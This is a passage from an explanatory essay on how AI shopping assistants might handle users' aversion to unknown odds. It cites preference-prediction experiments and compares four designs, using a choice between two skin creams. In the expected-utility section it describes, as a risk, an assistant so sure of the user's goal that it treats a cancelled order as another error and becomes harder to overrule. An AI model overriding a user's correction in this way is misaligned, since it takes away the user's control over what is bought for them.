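These four studies tested only models that are small or a few generations old, not the leading models of late 2026. It's also unclear what the tested models would do with the two creams, because the urn prompts gave no estimate for the unknown urn, while the newer cream comes with a best estimate of 55 percent. A model that follows expected value whenever it has an estimate might order the newer cream. But a developer shouldn't assume that a model is neutral about unknown odds unless told otherwise. Only 27 percent of people in the Dutch panel were in the averse group, so an assistant that avoided unknown odds by default would be wrong about most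 users.

### Showing an assistant what to do, or telling it

Users can replace an assistant's default attitude with their own by describing it or letting the assistant see their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an online experiment with 267 people. Every lottery had known odds, so the experiment covered risk but not ambiguity.

Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, and had both predict the new choices.

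| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The gap between choices and instructions is small but statistically clear, and a repeat with GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they weren't easy choices that nearly everybody makes the same way. The last row suggests that the information can be put into words, but that people have trouble doing so. The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546.

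People also couldn't tell which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 percent of people and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. When people were asked to pick one agent to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which isn't significantly different from guessing. So an assistant that asks users how they want to be understood may not get a useful answer.

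Both agents were less accurate with people whose choices showed the patterns Allais made famous, and the drop was larger for the agent with written instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have to explain more, since they must describe how they treat probabilities as well as how much they value money. Ambiguity would probably make this harder. The user with the rash would have to say which success rates seem plausible, how much the uncertainty matters, and whether the answer would differ for a hotel.

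There are two reasons to be cautious about the advantage of choices. The experiment took about half an hour, so the agents were predicting choices that people made minutes later. The Dutch panel suggests that much of a person's measured attitude to ambiguity lasts only for one sitting, so two choices from November might be much worse at predicting choices in May. Also, an agent scores well by matching whatever the person chose, even if the person would have called that choice a mistake.

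The two Claude agents made different predictions for about a quarter of the new choices. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. Two assistants with identical information could therefore make different purchases for the same user. If a user writes "get whatever is most likely to work" but keeps buying the older cream, that is a good time for the assistant to ask about the mismatch.

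### Proxies and tools

How closely an assistant should follow its user also depends on which kind of assistant the user agreed to use. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should reproduce the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to get good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow bounds. The proxy model amounts to the deferential view that Thoma describes, while the tool model allows a fixed attitude.

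They compare this to the difference between a personal assistant, whose client decides how the work is done, and a lawyer, who must also follow professional rules. A shopping assistant that has learned someone's tastes over a year looks like a proxy. A pharmacy's website that recommends one cream to every visitor with a rash looks like a tool, and visitors have less reason to expect it to share their caution.

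Clatterbuck and colleagues consider calibrating an assistant to its user by imitating the user's behaviour, following written instructions, or fitting a model of the user's preferences. They are wary of questionnaires about imaginary gambles because hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly and different ways of asking give inconsistent results. They suggest starting with a general classification of users by attitude to risk, which requires no learning.

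That advice carries over to ambiguity with one change. Clatterbuck and colleagues list ambiguity aversion as one kind of risk aversion, but they focus on people who want to avoid bad outcomes. Both creams have the same bad outcome, so the assistant couldn't work out which one to order from how much the user fears it. It needs at least one real choice the user made between more certain odds and odds that were less certain but better on the best estimate.

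### Four designs for ordering the cream

Suppose the user has repeatedly bought the older cream, which works for 49 percent of people. The table shows what four designs would order now, when the newer cream could work for anywhere from 35 to 75 percent of people, and what they would order if a large trial narrowed that range to between 50 and 60 percent.

| Design | Order now | Order after the trial |
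|---|---|---|
| Copy the user's purchases | Older | Older |
| Maximise expected utility | Newer | Newer |
| Explain the trade-off and ask | The user's pick | The user's pick, probably newer |
| Learn the aversion within limits | Depends on the user and the limits | Newer |

#### Copy the user

If the user's ambiguity aversion is a value, an assistant that copies their past choices gets today's order right. It fails after the trial, because it has learned which cream the user bought but not why. If the aversion is a mistake, the assistant repeats it for as long as the user keeps using the assistant, and the user never tries the cream that might have changed their mind.

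The purchase record also becomes less informative once the assistant places the orders, because it fills up with the assistant's own decisions. An assistant that counted these as evidence would grow more confident that the user prefers the older cream, even if its first order came from the language model's tendency to avoid unknown odds. It should learn only from choices the user made.

#### Maximise expected utility

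If the aversion is a mistake and the 55 percent estimate is sound, this design gives the user what they would have wanted after thinking it through. If the aversion is a value, the assistant keeps buying something the user has been deliberately turning down.

The design could also make an assistant harder to overrule. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds on earlier work about a machine that can act at once or let a person approve the action first. The machine has less reason to wait if it is very sure what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. An assistant is close to that position if it is certain the user wants only clear skin and classes every Ellsberg choice as an error. If the user cancels the newer cream, the assistant will treat that as another error.

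When Bini and colleagues told language models to act like rational investors, the instruction had little effect. A developer who wants this design would do better to calculate expected utilities in ordinary software and use the language model for the conversation.

#### Explain the trade-off and ask

Asking helps because purchases alone can't show whether the aversion is a value or a mistake. Whether it's worth the user's time depends on how much is at stake. Say clear skin is worth $50 to the user. If the aversion is a mistake, ordering the older cream wastes six percentage points of success, worth $3. If it's a value, ordering the newer cream has a cost too. For a user who puts a weight of 0.8 on the worst case and 0.2 on the best, the newer cream is worth

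$$0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.43$$

which is six points below the older cream, so the wrong order again costs $3 by the user's own standards.

An assistant that thinks the two explanations equally likely will be wrong half the time if it doesn't ask. A reliable answer is therefore worth $1.50 on average, and an answer that is right three times out of four is worth half as much. That hardly justifies a two-minute explanation for one tube of cream. But if the answer settles twenty similar purchases, a reliable one is worth $30.

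If ambiguity aversion is a value, the main danger is that the assistant talks the user out of it. The assistant should give both sides, because hearing only one made a large difference to the students Kuzmics and colleagues tested. If the aversion is a mistake, the danger is that explaining it doesn't correct it. The lesson that Jia and colleagues gave removed only about half of the aversion.

#### Learn the aversion within limits

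The last design learns how cautious the user is and restricts what the assistant may do with that caution. The assistant could represent the caution with the weighted rule that Buchak uses, which puts a weight $w$ on the worst case and $1-w$ on the best. The newer cream is then worth $0.75 - 0.40w$, which is more than 0.49 when $w$ is below 0.65, so the assistant should order the newer cream for users below that weight and the older one for users above it. After the trial, the newer cream is worth at least 0.50 at any weight, so the assistant should order it for every user.

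Two choices can narrow the weight. If a user picks the older cream at 49 percent but would pick the newer one over a cream known to work for 43 percent, the weight is between 0.65 and 0.8. This estimate assumes the user accepts the range of 35 to 75 percent and answers consistently, so a careful assistant would treat it as a first guess.

One limit could be that the assistant never skips a free test, such as the one for mites, just to keep the odds known. Another could be that it offers a Raiffa hedge whenever one is available. A third could cap how much chance of success, by the best estimates, it will give up for known odds. The two creams are six percentage points apart, so a very cautious user would get the older cream under a 10-point cap and the newer one under a 5-point cap.

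If the aversion is a mistake, a 5-point ceiling means the user's caution loses them at most about 50 successes over a thousand such purchases, provided the estimates are right on average. If it's a value, the ceiling sometimes overrides it, and the choice of number is somewhat arbitrary. A user who has thought about it and wants known odds even when they lower the chance of success by six points could fairly object, so the assistant should state the ceiling and let the user raise it.

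For small, frequent purchases, this looks like the best of the four, since neither kind of error can grow very large and the user doesn't have to keep answering questions. For a rare and serious decision, explaining and asking is worth the time.

### Users who can't rank the creams

All four designs assume that the user has a preference to copy, correct or discover. But a user might be unable to say which is better, a known 49 percent chance or a range of 35 to 75 percent. Decision theorists call such preferences *incomplete*. Such a user isn't confused, because neither cream is better by the objective standard of Gilboa and his co-authors.

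Someone who can't compare two creams but has to buy one may take the older cream in March and the newer one in June. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to an assistant designed to assume a complete ranking. Language model training has the same problem, because developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say that the two can't be compared.

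A program that expects a complete ranking might decide that a user who switches back and forth between two creams is indifferent, when the user may be unable to rank them. A small discount would help distinguish the two cases. Taking a dollar off the newer cream should lead an indifferent user to choose it. A user who can't rank the creams will probably keep wavering, because a dollar off doesn't make it easier to compare a known chance with a wide range of possible chances.

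Benavoli and colleagues want an assistant to represent its own uncertainty about what the person wants, to allow for options that the person can't compare, and to leave the decision to the person when it is unsure. This protects a user who values known odds, since the assistant won't overrule them. It also keeps the assistant from assuming an aversion that a user doesn't have. But it doesn't help a user whose caution is a mistake, because they can make the same mistake again when the assistant leaves the decision to them.

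It could also produce many questions. With a range of 35 to 75 percent, the newer cream can't be ranked against any alternative whose known success rate falls inside that range, and the evidence for many new products is this thin. People hire an assistant partly to avoid such decisions. The user could instead settle these cases in advance with a simple rule, such as buying whichever cream is cheaper, and ask the assistant to check back only when the range narrows enough to rank one cream above the other.
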